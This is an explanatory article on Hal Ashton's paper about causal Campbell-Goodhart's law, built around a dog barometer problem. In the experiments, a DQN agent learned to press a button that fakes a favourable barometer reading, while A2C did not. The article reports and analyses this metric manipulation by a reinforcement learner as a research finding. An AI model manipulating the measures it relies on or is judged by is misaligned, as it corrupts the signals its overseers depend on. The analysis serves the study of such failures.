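# Hal Ashton's "Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning"

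## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the causal variant

Hal Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is about the common mistake of trying to bring about a good outcome by acting on something that only predicts it. Ashton, then a PhD student in computer science at University College London, wrote a toy problem in which a simulated dog can press a button to make a barometer read high before going for a walk. Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, on this problem. When the dog could not observe the air pressure, DQN (deep Q-network) learned to press the button in every training run, while A2C (advantage actor-critic) never did. The paper formalizes one example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law and offers no general theory of that law or Campbell's.

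Ashton posted the paper on arXiv on 2 November 2020 and a revision on 18 February 2021. The published version is on pages 67 to 73 of volume 2 of the proceedings of the 13th International Conference on Agents and Artificial Intelligence (ICAART 2021), held online from 4 to 6 February 2021.

### Two laws and a joint name

Goodhart's law began as a remark about British monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found an apparently stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy, national income and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could keep money under control. The relation broke down within a couple of years. Banks were now free to compete for deposits by offering higher interest,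 and the broad measure of money grew much faster than the old equation predicted. A narrower measure continued to fit its equation. Much the same happened abroad, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote, half as a joke, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volumes, lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Ashton cites the 1984 reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, whose abstract calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

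Campbell's law comes from Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on how to tell whether public programmes achieve anything. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". According to these laws, the more a society relies on a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law is usually dated to 1979, the year of the journal version.

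One of Campbell's cases shows how both an indicator and the process it measures can be corrupted. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had a culprit. The pressure also corrupted the justice system, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In another case, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to test items. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but lost their value when the scores became the goal. He took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

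Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap but differ. Campbell's requires people with a stake in the number, while Goodhart's wording requires only a regularity and someone who relies on it, so it can apply even when nobody cheats. Ashton quotes the best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in a 1997 article on auditing British universities.

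Ashton uses the joint name "Campbell-Goodhart" because the two laws appeared at about the same time and are close analogues, so a shared name should help people in different fields understand one another. Ashton takes this argument from a 2018 article by Rodamar on the rival claims of Campbell and Goodhart. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with identifying the problem first and Goodhart with arriving at it independently. Despite the joint name, the toy problem involves a single agent that interferes with the instrument it relies on, with no corrupt officials or other second party.

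### Reading a barometer and setting one

A barometer without the dog illustrates the problem. Suppose air pressure is high on half of all days, the barometer always shows the pressure correctly, and the chance of sunshine is 80% after high pressure and 20% after low pressure. Someone who sees a high reading should then expect an 80% chance of sun.

Now suppose that the same person, without looking first, pushes the needle to "high" and holds it there. The chance of sun stays at 0.5, as it was before anyone touched the instrument. The dial reads high in both cases, but this time it does so because the person moved the needle.

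A causal graph shows this difference. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, so changing the first from outside could change the second. The barometer's graph has one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the weather. There is no arrow between the reading and the weather because they are correlated only through their shared cause.

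The graph also gives a recipe for the probabilities, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Writing p for pressure, b for the barometer reading and w for the weather:

P(p, b, w) = P(p) × P(b | p) × P(w | p)

Each factor describes a separate piece of machinery. The middle one is the barometer doing its job. A hand on the needle puts that piece out of action, because the reading now depends on the hand and no longer on the pressure. This is an intervention: setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the graph, the arrow into the reading disappears. In the formula, the middle factor drops out:

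P(p, w | do(b)) = P(p) × P(w | p)

The "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and marks a value that someone has set, as opposed to one that someone has merely seen. Adding up over the two possible pressures gives the chance of sun after the push:

P(sun | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

whereas P(sun | high) = 0.8.

An intervention deletes only the arrows that lead into a variable because it replaces whatever normally determines that variable and leaves the other causal relationships unchanged. If a machine could raise the air pressure itself, the arrow from pressure to weather would remain, and the chance of sun would rise to 0.8. Forcing the barometer removes the arrow from pressure to the reading, so the pressure can no longer be inferred from the dial. Ashton makes this point about the dog's button, which acts on the reading in this way.

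No amount of data on past readings and weather would reveal the problem. A rival theory could hold that the barometer causes the weather, with a high reading bringing sun 80% of the time and a low one 20%. With the numbers above, this theory predicts the same record of readings and weather as the true one, but it wrongly implies that pushing the needle up would make sun more likely. Choosing between the two theories requires either some knowledge of the mechanism or an experiment in which somebody pushes the needle and watches what follows. Ashton takes the general form of this claim from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, which places questions about intervention one rung above questions we can answer from correlations on a ladder of causal questions.

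### Four variants and three causal forms

Goodhart's remark covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant set out to separate them. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it (they also call it a metric). A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. They distinguish four variants:

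- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the cases with the highest proxy also picks cases with lucky noise, and the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggested.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values takes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the causal structure that tied the proxy to the goal.
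- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, bring about the collapse.

Campbell's law falls under the adversarial heading in this scheme, which fits his police officers well enough.

The regressional and extremal effects need only selection, whereas a causal effect needs an intervention. A regulator who accepts every case above some threshold is choosing among cases that already exist, like a person who stays at home until the barometer reads high. Intervening is like moving the barometer's needle by hand. A causal effect can occur even when the regulator understands the system correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate for the site as it stands, but enough windmills will slow the wind there and put the model out of date.

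They divide causal Goodhart into three forms, according to where in the graph the regulator steps in.

In a shared-cause intervention, a third variable X causes both the goal and the proxy, and the regulator sets X. Their example is a pair of tests on which students' scores are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. A teacher who trains the whole class in test-taking removes some of this shared variation, so the correlation is likely to fall. Suppose the proxy is X plus one random error and the goal is X plus another, with the errors independent of each other and of X. The covariance of proxy and goal is then the variance of X. If the regulator fixes X at a single value, that variance is zero, and the remaining variation in the proxy is unrelated to the goal.

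This form need not do any harm. Raising the air pressure, a shared cause of the barometer reading and the weather, would bring more sun. But if the pressure were always high, the barometer would always read high and would no longer help predict wet days. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the overall result may be no worse than before, but that further optimization on the same proxy can be counterproductive.

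The causal graph of an intermediary intervention is a chain in which the goal affects X and X affects the proxy. The regulator sets X, which breaks the link from the goal to X. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example, but treating a fever can be one. An infection raises the body's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Suppose a doctor wants the patient free of infection, watches the thermometer, and gives a drug that holds the temperature at 37 degrees regardless of the infection. The reading is now normal, but it no longer depends on the infection, which may not have improved.

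Metric manipulation is the crudest of the three. The regulator sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else, and it makes no difference how proxy and goal were connected beforehand, since every arrow into the proxy goes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who alters the students' grades. Nobody has learned more or less as a result. What suffers is the grade as a source of information, which becomes useless if the teacher alters all of them and merely worse if the teacher alters some. (They count this as metric manipulation only if the teacher is also the regulator. A teacher who doctors grades to impress somebody else is an agent with separate aims, and belongs with the adversarial cases.)

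The person who moves the needle by hand is doing the same thing as that teacher, and Ashton classifies the dog barometer problem as metric manipulation. Moving the needle is harmless in itself because it doesn't affect the weather. It does harm when someone then uses the reading as if the barometer had produced it.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is an interesting place to look for this error because a reinforcement learner is always intervening and learning from the results. One might expect it to discover for itself that moving a barometer's needle does not bring sunshine. Yet the field has said little about causality, and Ashton notes that its canonical textbook, by Sutton and Barto, never explicitly refers to it.

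The learner, or agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. After each action it receives a reward, a number that the designer defines and that may be negative. The agent's policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to everything the agent might observe. Learning means looking for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much less, and the agent tries to maximize the expected value of

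r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ at 0.95, the figure in Ashton's paper, a reward of 10 is worth 9.5 if it comes one step later and about 9.0 if it comes two steps later. So waiting has a price, even when nobody charges for it.

The value of an action is the expected discounted total reward from taking it now and then following a given policy, often the best one available. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore have a high value if it leads to large rewards later. An agent that knew the true value of every action under the best policy could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

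All of this is simplest when the agent can observe everything that affects what happens next. A hidden state is a fact that affects what happens next but that the agent cannot observe, such as the air pressure in the dog barometer problem. When there is a hidden state, two situations may look identical to the agent but call for different actions, and an algorithm that treats the current observation as the complete state will assign them a single value. Methods for handling hidden states exist, but Ashton chose not to use them because he wanted to find out what happens when someone applies the ordinary methods naively.

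The last distinction is between on-policy and off-policy methods. An on-policy method, such as A2C, tries to improve the policy the agent is currently following and learns from experience gathered under that policy, so the agent needs new experience whenever the policy changes. An off-policy method, such as DQN, estimates the value of the best policy without having to follow it, so it can learn from random exploration or from stored records of what the agent did under earlier policies.

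## The dog barometer problem and its best strategies

A dog in a house in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It has a smart coat, which it likes to wear in the rain but not in the sun, and it must decide whether to wear the coat before it leaves. It can see the current weather through the window, but the right choice depends on the weather during the walk. The house also has a barometer with a button that makes it read high. The episode ends when the dog goes out.

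Ashton took the barometer from a lecture by Ricardo Silva at University College London. The case of a barometer, air pressure and a storm is much older, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls it "a stock example of philosophers". The dog version adds somebody with a motive for touching the dial and a penalty for each mistake.

### The model

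Time runs in steps. At step t the air pressure is Pₜ, the barometer reading Bₜ, the weather Wₜ and the dog's action Aₜ. Pressure and reading are each high or low, and the weather is rain or sun. One equation gives the causal structure (with Pr for probability, since P now stands for pressure):

Pr(Pₜ, Bₜ, Wₜ | Pₜ₋₁, Bₜ₋₁, Wₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) = Pr(Pₜ | Pₜ₋₁) × Pr(Bₜ | Pₜ, Aₜ₋₁) × Pr(Wₜ | Pₜ₋₁)

The first factor describes the pressure, which depends only on its value one step earlier and stays the same with probability 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. The second factor describes the barometer, which shows the present pressure correctly with probability 0.9, unless the dog pressed the button one step earlier, in which case it always reads high. The third factor describes the weather, which depends on the previous step's pressure. The probability of sun is 0.9 after high pressure and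 0.1 after low pressure.

In the problem's causal graph, each pressure has arrows to the next pressure, to the reading at the same step and to the weather one step later. Each action has an arrow to the next reading. No path leads from the button to the weather, so pressing it intervenes only on the reading, and pressing it to get a good reading is metric manipulation.

The barometer is useful because the weather lags the pressure by one step. A dog that leaves at step t walks in the weather of step t+1, which depends on the pressure Pₜ, and the barometer reading Bₜ measures Pₜ. The weather the dog sees through the window at step t depends on the earlier pressure, Pₜ₋₁.

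The dog has four possible actions: wait, press the button, leave with the coat on, or leave without it. Leaving brings one of these rewards:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting and pressing each take one step and give a reward of −1. Ashton calls this penalty optional and says designers often add one to give the learner some feedback before the end. The arXiv version mistakenly applies the penalty to leaving without a coat instead of to waiting, but the published version corrects this. The discount factor is 0.95.

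Ashton models the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The dog can't observe the pressure, so its observations don't meet that condition. Ashton concedes in a footnote that a partially observable Markov decision process, which allows for hidden states, would be the better model, but deliberately doesn't use one. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, had already described ignoring the hidden state as the most naive strategy. In their example, an agent looking for a printer can end up in either of two halls that look the same but require different turns. The dog similarly faces two situations that look the same to it, the natural high, a high reading the barometer produced by itself, and the pressed high, which the button produced.

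### When pressure does not persist

Ashton gives no expected values for the possible strategies, so the values below are calculated from the paper's tables, at first without the discount factor.

In the first experiment the pressure is high or low with equal probability at every step, whatever it was before. The weather in the window is then no help, and the dog has only the barometer. After a natural high, the pressure really is high with probability 0.9. Sun can follow in two ways, either because the reading was right and the weather followed the pressure, or because both went wrong:

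Pr(sun | natural high) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Leaving without a coat is then worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12.

After a natural low, the chance of sun is 0.18, and the dog does better with the coat on, for an expected reward of 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84. The low reading is just as reliable as the high one, but a walk in the rain gives a reward of only 4 even with the coat on.

If the barometer reads high because it was pressed, the chance of sun is still 0.5, since it would have read high whatever the air pressure. Leaving without a coat then has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0, compared with −2 for leaving with one.

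Now take a dog that waits until the barometer reads high and then leaves without a coat. Call the value of this strategy V. Half the time the first reading is high and the dog collects 5.12. Otherwise it pays 1 and is back where it started:

V = 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1 + V), so V = 4.12

On average the dog waits once, which is why the answer is exactly 1 less than 5.12.

A less patient dog leaves at once, and wears the coat only if the barometer reads low. This strategy is worth 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × 1.84 = 3.48.

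The dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low and then goes out without a coat gets 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = 2.06, half as much as the dog that waits. These figures fit the average rewards of 4.15 and 2.05 that Ashton measured for trained agents using the two strategies, so the reported rewards evidently include the penalty for waiting but are not discounted.

After a low reading, waiting and pressing both give a reward of −1 and take equally long. Waiting brings a fresh reading from a working barometer, and the position is then worth 4.12 again. Pressing brings a reading that carries no information, and a walk worth 0. If a pressed high were as good as a natural one, pressing after a low reading would be worth −1 + 5.12 = 4.12, against −1 + 4.12 = 3.12 for waiting. An agent that assumed this would value the pressing strategy as a whole at 4.62 and rank it the best of the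 three, although it is actually the worst.

Discounting doesn't change the ranking of the strategies. The value of waiting for a high reading falls to 3.92 because some walks come late. Dressing by the barometer stays at 3.48 because the dog never delays, and pressing stays at 2.06 because the walk it delays is worth nothing.

### When pressure persists

In the second experiment, the pressure stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.75, so a low reading also makes high pressure less likely at the next step. Just after a first low reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.1. One step later, that probability has risen only to 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, so the next reading will be high with probability 0.34, compared with 0.5 in the first experiment. A high reading at that point is also less reliable because it contradicts the earlier one, and the pressure is then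 high with probability 0.79 instead of 0.9. A dog that waits for a high reading before walking now waits 1.54 steps on average, and its walk is worth less.

The weather in the window, useless before, is now a second clue. Sun today means that the previous pressure was high with probability 0.9, so the present pressure is high with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Combining this with a natural reading by Bayes' rule gives four situations for a dog that has just started:

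| Reading and present weather | Chance that pressure is high | Chance of sun on the walk | Better way to leave, and its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, sun | 0.95 | 0.86 | No coat, 5.82 |
| High, rain | 0.79 | 0.74 | No coat, 3.76 |
| Low, sun | 0.21 | 0.26 | Coat, 0.82 |
| Low, rain | 0.05 | 0.14 | Coat, 2.36 |

The strategy that Ashton identifies as optimal for the second experiment is to dress by the barometer and leave at once, but to wait if the reading is low and the sun is out. In that case the two clues conflict, and wearing a coat in the sun carries a large penalty. Leaving is worth only 0.82, whereas waiting a step and then following the same strategy is worth about 2.07. In the other three situations, it's better to leave at once.

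The undiscounted values of the four strategies in the two experiments are:

| Strategy | Pressure does not persist | Pressure persists |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading | 4.12 | 2.80 |
| Dress by the barometer | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Dress by the barometer, but wait if it is low and sunny | 3.66 | 3.69 |
| Press when low, then leave without a coat | 2.06 | 0.78 |

Pressing is also less valuable than before. In the first experiment, a high reading produced by pressing gave no information about the weather, but in the second, it is a sign of rain if the dog presses only after low readings. The low reading probably reflected low pressure, which tends to last, so the chance of sun when the dog goes out is only 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. Leaving without a coat is then worth −2.56.

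After the dog presses the button, the dial and the weather are still correlated, but in the opposite direction, even though the button has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which an experimenter looks at the air pressure and sets the barometer to match. The dial then still predicts storms without causing them. To find out whether the dial affects the weather, the experimenter has to set it independently of the pressure, for example with a randomizing device. The dog doesn't do this, because it presses only when it dislikes the reading.

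### One remembered bit

Suppose the dog looks only at the dial and forgets what it has just done. If a fraction q of the high readings in its experience came from pressing, then in the first experiment sun follows a high reading with probability 0.82 − 0.32q, and leaving without a coat after a high reading is worth 5.12 × (1 − q) on average. This value isn't fixed, because q depends on the dog's habits. It is 5.12 for a dog that only ever waits (q = 0) and 2.56 for a dog that presses after every low reading (q = 1/2).

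If the dog remembers one bit, whether its last action was a press, it can tell a natural high reading from one it caused by pressing. Leaving is then worth 5.12 after a natural high, 1.84 after a natural low and 0 after a pressed high, and these values don't depend on the dog's past habits.

This is a small case of a general remedy. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore argue that the only way to act well across a wide range of environments is to use memory of earlier actions and observations to work out the current state. In principle, the dog could keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has observed and done. But Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) point out in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that calculating a belief state requires a model of the environment, which a learner doesn't have. In practice, learners use something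 simpler, such as the last few observations or a memory that they update with each action and new observation.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which such a memory loses nothing that matters. Given the memory and the next action, the rest of the history must not improve the prediction of the reward or of the next memory. In the first experiment, the reading and the remembered bit together meet both conditions. The reward for leaving depends on the present pressure, and the only information from earlier steps that helps predict that pressure is whether the reading is natural. Pressing always makes the next memory a pressed high, and waiting makes it a natural high or a natural low with equal probability.

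It is then enough to solve a problem with three states, and no strategy can do better than the solution, however much it remembers. With discounting, waiting is worth −1 + 0.95 × 3.92 = 2.73. This is more than leaving with the coat after a natural low (1.84) or leaving after a pressed high (0), so a dog that has pressed the button by mistake should wait for the barometer to recover. Pressing after a low reading is worth −1 + 0.95 × 2.73 = 1.59, which is less than waiting or leaving with the coat.

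The best strategy in the first experiment is therefore to wait for a high reading. A dog that follows it never presses the button and doesn't need the bit, but the bit matters while a dog is still learning the value of pressing.

When pressure persists, one bit is no longer enough, because earlier readings and earlier weather also help predict the present pressure. How much a short memory loses depends on how quickly the past stops mattering. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) studied learners that use a fixed window of recent observations and actions, and proved that the loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows, under certain conditions on how fast the influence of the starting point fades. In the dog's problem, the influence of past pressure fades quickly. Even if the dog knew for certain that the pressure was high five steps ago, it would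 put the chance of high pressure now at only 0.52, so a window of a few steps should lose very little.

Ashton accepts that adding past observations and actions might solve the problem, but argues that in real applications causal effects may last arbitrarily long, so more history would not help. This is a fair concern for systems where the effects of past actions fade slowly, or where observations reveal too little about the hidden state. It doesn't apply to the first experiment, where remembering a single action fully solves the problem.

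## Why DQN pressed the button and A2C did not

### The experiments

Ashton coded the dog barometer problem as a simulated environment and trained DQN and A2C on it with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning methods. According to its *Changelog*, Stable-Baselines3 added DQN on 3 August 2020, three months before the paper appeared. Every neural network had two layers of 64 neurons.

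In both experiments, Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure hidden and ten times with it visible, as a baseline. A2C trained for 20,000 episodes and DQN, which learns less efficiently, for 100,000. Ashton then measured the resulting strategies over 10,000 episodes. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the average reward that the reported strategies should earn, calculated from the paper's probabilities and rewards.

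| Pressure | Algorithm | Strategies (number of runs) | Reported reward | Calculated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not persist, visible | A2C | Wait for high pressure (7), dress by the pressure (3) | 4.80 | 5.16 |
| Does not persist, visible | DQN | Wait for high pressure (10) | 5.39 | 5.40 |
| Does not persist, hidden | A2C | Wait for a high reading (10) | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Does not persist, hidden | DQN | Press when low (10) | 2.05 | 2.06 |
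| Persists, visible | A2C | Dress by the pressure (10) | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Persists, visible | DQN | Dress by the pressure (10) | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Persists, hidden | A2C | Dress by the barometer, but wait if it is low and sunny (10) | 3.58 | 3.69 |
| Persists, hidden | DQN | Press when low (8), press unless high and sunny (2) | 0.87 | 0.82 |

When the pressure was visible, neither algorithm pressed the button, and DQN found the best strategy every time. DQN went wrong only when the pressure was hidden. In two runs of the second experiment, DQN even pressed the button after a high reading if it was raining. Ashton counts this as a slight improvement because the dog at least uses the weather, and the calculated values support this (0.97 against 0.78).

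The paper has two slips in this section. The caption of the first results table says that A2C recovers the optimal strategy of dressing by the barometer, but the table and the text both show that A2C waited for a high reading. A2C's average of 4.80 with visible pressure also doesn't match the reported split of seven runs that waited for high pressure and three that dressed by the pressure. Waiting is worth 5.40 and dressing by the pressure 4.60, so the average should be 5.16. The opposite split would give 4.84, so Ashton may have swapped the counts. If so, A2C learned the second-best strategy in most of its runs with visible pressure. Neither slip affects the results with hidden pressure.

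Ten runs are enough to show that the two algorithms behaved differently, but not that A2C would never press the button. An algorithm that pressed it in a quarter of runs would have about a 6% chance of not pressing it in any of ten runs.

### Ashton's hypothesis

Ashton suggests two related causes, both features of DQN. One is experience replay, in which DQN stores its past steps and learns from random batches of them. The stored steps don't include the previous action, so good walks after a natural high get mixed up with disappointing ones after a pressed high. Ashton links this to the problem of combining data gathered under different conditions, which Bareinboim and Pearl call the data-fusion problem. The other suspected cause is off-policy learning, which might credit the pressing strategy with rewards that the dog earned without pressing.

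A2C's success surprised Ashton, since its observations were as poor as DQN's. He tentatively attributes it to A2C learning only about the policy it is following, which carries some information about what the dog has just done. He did not test this explanation, and says further work should find out whether A2C's good performance is consistent or an artefact of this environment.

The mixing is real, but it can't fully explain the difference. A2C's networks don't receive the previous action either, so they too must give natural and pressed highs the same value. Mixing alone also makes the button look worse, because the bad walks after pressing lower the value of a high reading. A full explanation must also cover why DQN doesn't attribute those walks to the press.

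### How the press escapes the blame

The calculations from here on are not Ashton's. They use the first experiment unless stated otherwise, with his discount factor of 0.95.

DQN stores each step as an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. In training it draws a batch of stored steps and moves its estimate for each action towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value at the next observation)

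If the action ended the episode, the target is the reward. Bootstrapping means using the learner's own estimate for the next observation in place of the reward that eventually came. The Stable-Baselines3 code for DQN bootstraps after a single step.

Suppose the dog presses after a low reading, goes out without its coat and gets rained on. The −8 lowers the estimate for leaving without a coat after a high reading. The target for the press doesn't include the −8. It includes only the −1 for the delay and the estimated value of a high reading, which also reflects sunny walks after high readings that occurred without a press.

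Write V(H) for the learner's value of a high reading and V(L) for its value of a low one. After a low reading, the two ways of staying indoors get these values:

press: −1 + 0.95 × V(H)

wait: −1 + 0.95 × (V(H) + V(L)) / 2

A one-step learner's estimated value for pressing exceeds its estimate for waiting by 0.95 × (V(H) − V(L)) / 2, so it prefers pressing whenever it values high readings more than low ones. An on-policy learner that bootstraps after one step would make the same mistake.

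The dog can also put its coat on and leave, which is worth 1.84 after a low reading. For pressing to beat that, V(H) must exceed 2.99. Leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 after a natural high and 0 after a pressed one, so more than about 58% of the walks without a coat after a high reading must have followed a natural high. Whether they do depends on how the dog behaved while it gathered the data:

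| How the learner estimates values after a low reading | Press | Wait | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, data from random actions (60% natural) | 1.92 | 1.37 | 1.84 |
| One step, data from pressing after every low (50% natural) | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| One step, data with hardly any presses (nearly 100% natural) | 3.86 | 3.27 | 1.84 |
| Whole episodes, for a dog that waits when low and leaves when high | −1.00 | 2.73 | 1.84 |

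In the third row, the dog already follows the best strategy, so it collects almost only natural highs, and those data make the button look most attractive. A one-step learner would therefore abandon the best strategy even if it started with it.

When the learner uses whole episodes, as in the last row, it adds up the rewards that actually followed each action. A press followed by a walk without a coat gets −1 on average, and the ranking is correct.

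### The library's settings

A2C has an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each observation. After a short stretch of play, A2C compares the return that followed each action with the critic's estimate and makes the action more likely if the return was higher.

Stable-Baselines3's *A2C* page gives a default stretch of five steps, within which the actual rewards count in full. If the dog presses and then leaves within the same stretch, the press is credited with the actual outcome of the walk. A2C uses the critic's value of a high reading only when the press is the last of the five steps, which should be true of about one press in five. Even if that value were 5.12, pressing would average about −1 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 5.12 = −0.03, far below the return for the coat. So the default settings give A2C nearly the same ranking as whole-episode returns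 would, and return length is a good candidate for why it avoided the button.

This account fits DQN less well. Stable-Baselines3's *DQN* page lists a memory of 1,000,000 steps. An episode lasts two steps on average under random actions and 1.5 under the pressing strategy, so DQN probably never discarded anything. It also collects 50,000 steps before it starts to learn. If all of these come from random actions, 60% of the relevant highs are natural at that point, just over the 58% threshold. But once the dog starts pressing after every low reading, the share falls below the threshold within a few thousand steps, and a learner that tracked the averages exactly would switch to the coat. Natural highs would then build up again until pressing looked better. On this account, DQN should alternate between pressing and dressing by the barometer, but it ended up pressing in all ten runs.

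The likely answer is in the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Squared error leads an estimate to the average reward. The Stable-Baselines3 code for DQN instead uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors below 1 but grows only in proportion to larger ones. A reward of −8 then pulls on a high estimate no harder than a mildly disappointing one would. When the possible rewards are 8 and −8, the more frequent one wins, and the estimate settles close to it. If the chance of sun is s, and s is above one half, it settles at

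8 − (1 − s) / s

For a dog that presses after every low reading, sun follows a high reading with probability 0.66, so the estimate is 7.48, although the true average is 2.56. The learner then values pressing after a low reading at 6.11, waiting at 5.46 and leaving with the coat at 3.78. Pressing therefore has the highest estimated value on the dog's own data, even without old random steps. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.a2c.a2c* shows that A2C's critic uses squared error, so the two algorithms also differed in their loss functions.

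In the second experiment, the Huber loss again favors pressing the button when the data come from random actions. After a low reading in the rain, a learner that used averages would value pressing at 1.69 and the coat at 2.36, while one that used the Huber loss would value them at 5.87 and 3.84. This advantage disappears if the dog keeps pressing, because sun then follows a high reading in the rain only 43% of the time and the estimated value of leaving without a coat falls sharply. DQN's pressing in this experiment must therefore have depended on old stored data, or on training that ended before the estimates adjusted. Ashton suspects experience replay, and may well be right here.

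All this assumes that Ashton's runs used the library's default settings, and some details don't match. The default discount factor is 0.99, while the paper sets 0.95 for the problem, though using 0.99 would only lower the threshold from 58% to 56%. The paper gives training length in episodes, but the library's training function counts steps. If DQN trained for 100,000 steps, it spent half of them collecting data before its first update. Ashton also reports Tanh activations in every network, whereas DQN's default in version 1.0 of Stable-Baselines3 is ReLU.

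### Averages over a hidden state

The dependence on past behaviour is a general feature of Q-learning, the method behind DQN, when it treats observations as if they were complete states. Kara and Yüksel note that earlier work proved that such learning converges under mild conditions but did not explain what the limit means.

Sinha and colleagues show that a version with regularization, an extra term that can, for example, encourage the learner to keep its actions varied, converges to the solution of an artificial problem that treats each observation as a state. The rewards and transitions in that problem are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often each one occurs under the behaviour that produced the data. In the dog's case, the high reading is a single state, and its value depends on how often the dog pressed. The theorem assumes a table of values and fixed behaviour, so it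 doesn't cover DQN, which uses a neural network and changes its behaviour as it learns.

The gap between one-step and whole-episode estimates also arises in other problems. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* that, for a fixed policy, the two estimates agree whenever the agent observes the full state and almost always differ in a broad class of problems with hidden states. One of their examples is a T-shaped maze. The colour of the first square tells the agent which way to turn at the end of the corridor, but the junction looks the same whatever that colour was. A one-step learner that sees only the current square in effect solves an averaged maze, in which turning up reaches the goal half the time regardless of the first colour.

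For a dog that follows the pressing strategy, the one-step value of pressing after a low reading is 1.43 and the whole-episode value is −1. Someone training the dog could compute both values from the dog's experience without knowing that air pressure exists, and the difference of 2.43 would be a sign that the observations leave something out. Allen and colleagues use the difference as such a sign and also train agents to reduce it by learning what to remember.

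Off-policy learning still contributes indirectly. Long returns from old data include the results of actions the dog chose under an earlier policy and might not choose now. One-step targets avoid this problem, so they suit a method that reuses old experience. But return length and on-policy learning are separate choices, and Ashton's comparison changes both, along with the loss function, the use of stored data and the amount of training.

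### The missing controls

The most direct control would be to run A2C with a stretch of one step instead of five, which requires changing only one setting. A2C should still wait for a high reading if on-policy learning protected it, but should stop waiting if the length of the returns did. In the latter case, the calculation predicts that the dog will press the button after about 71% of low readings and put on its coat after the rest, because the two actions look equally good at that rate.

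The reverse control is DQN with longer returns, which Stable-Baselines3 now offers as an option (*Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*). Running DQN with squared error as well, with both one-step and longer returns, would separate the effect of the loss from that of bootstrapping. With one-step targets and squared error, DQN would probably press less reliably but still not learn to wait.

Adding the last action to the observation would test the role of the hidden state. In the first experiment, this should be enough for DQN with squared error to learn to wait. The outcome with the Huber loss is harder to predict. When the agent has pressed the button to get a high reading, walking without a coat is equally likely to return 8 or −8, and every estimate from −7 to 7 minimizes the expected Huber loss. A short run of sunny days in the data could therefore be enough for DQN to keep preferring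 the button.

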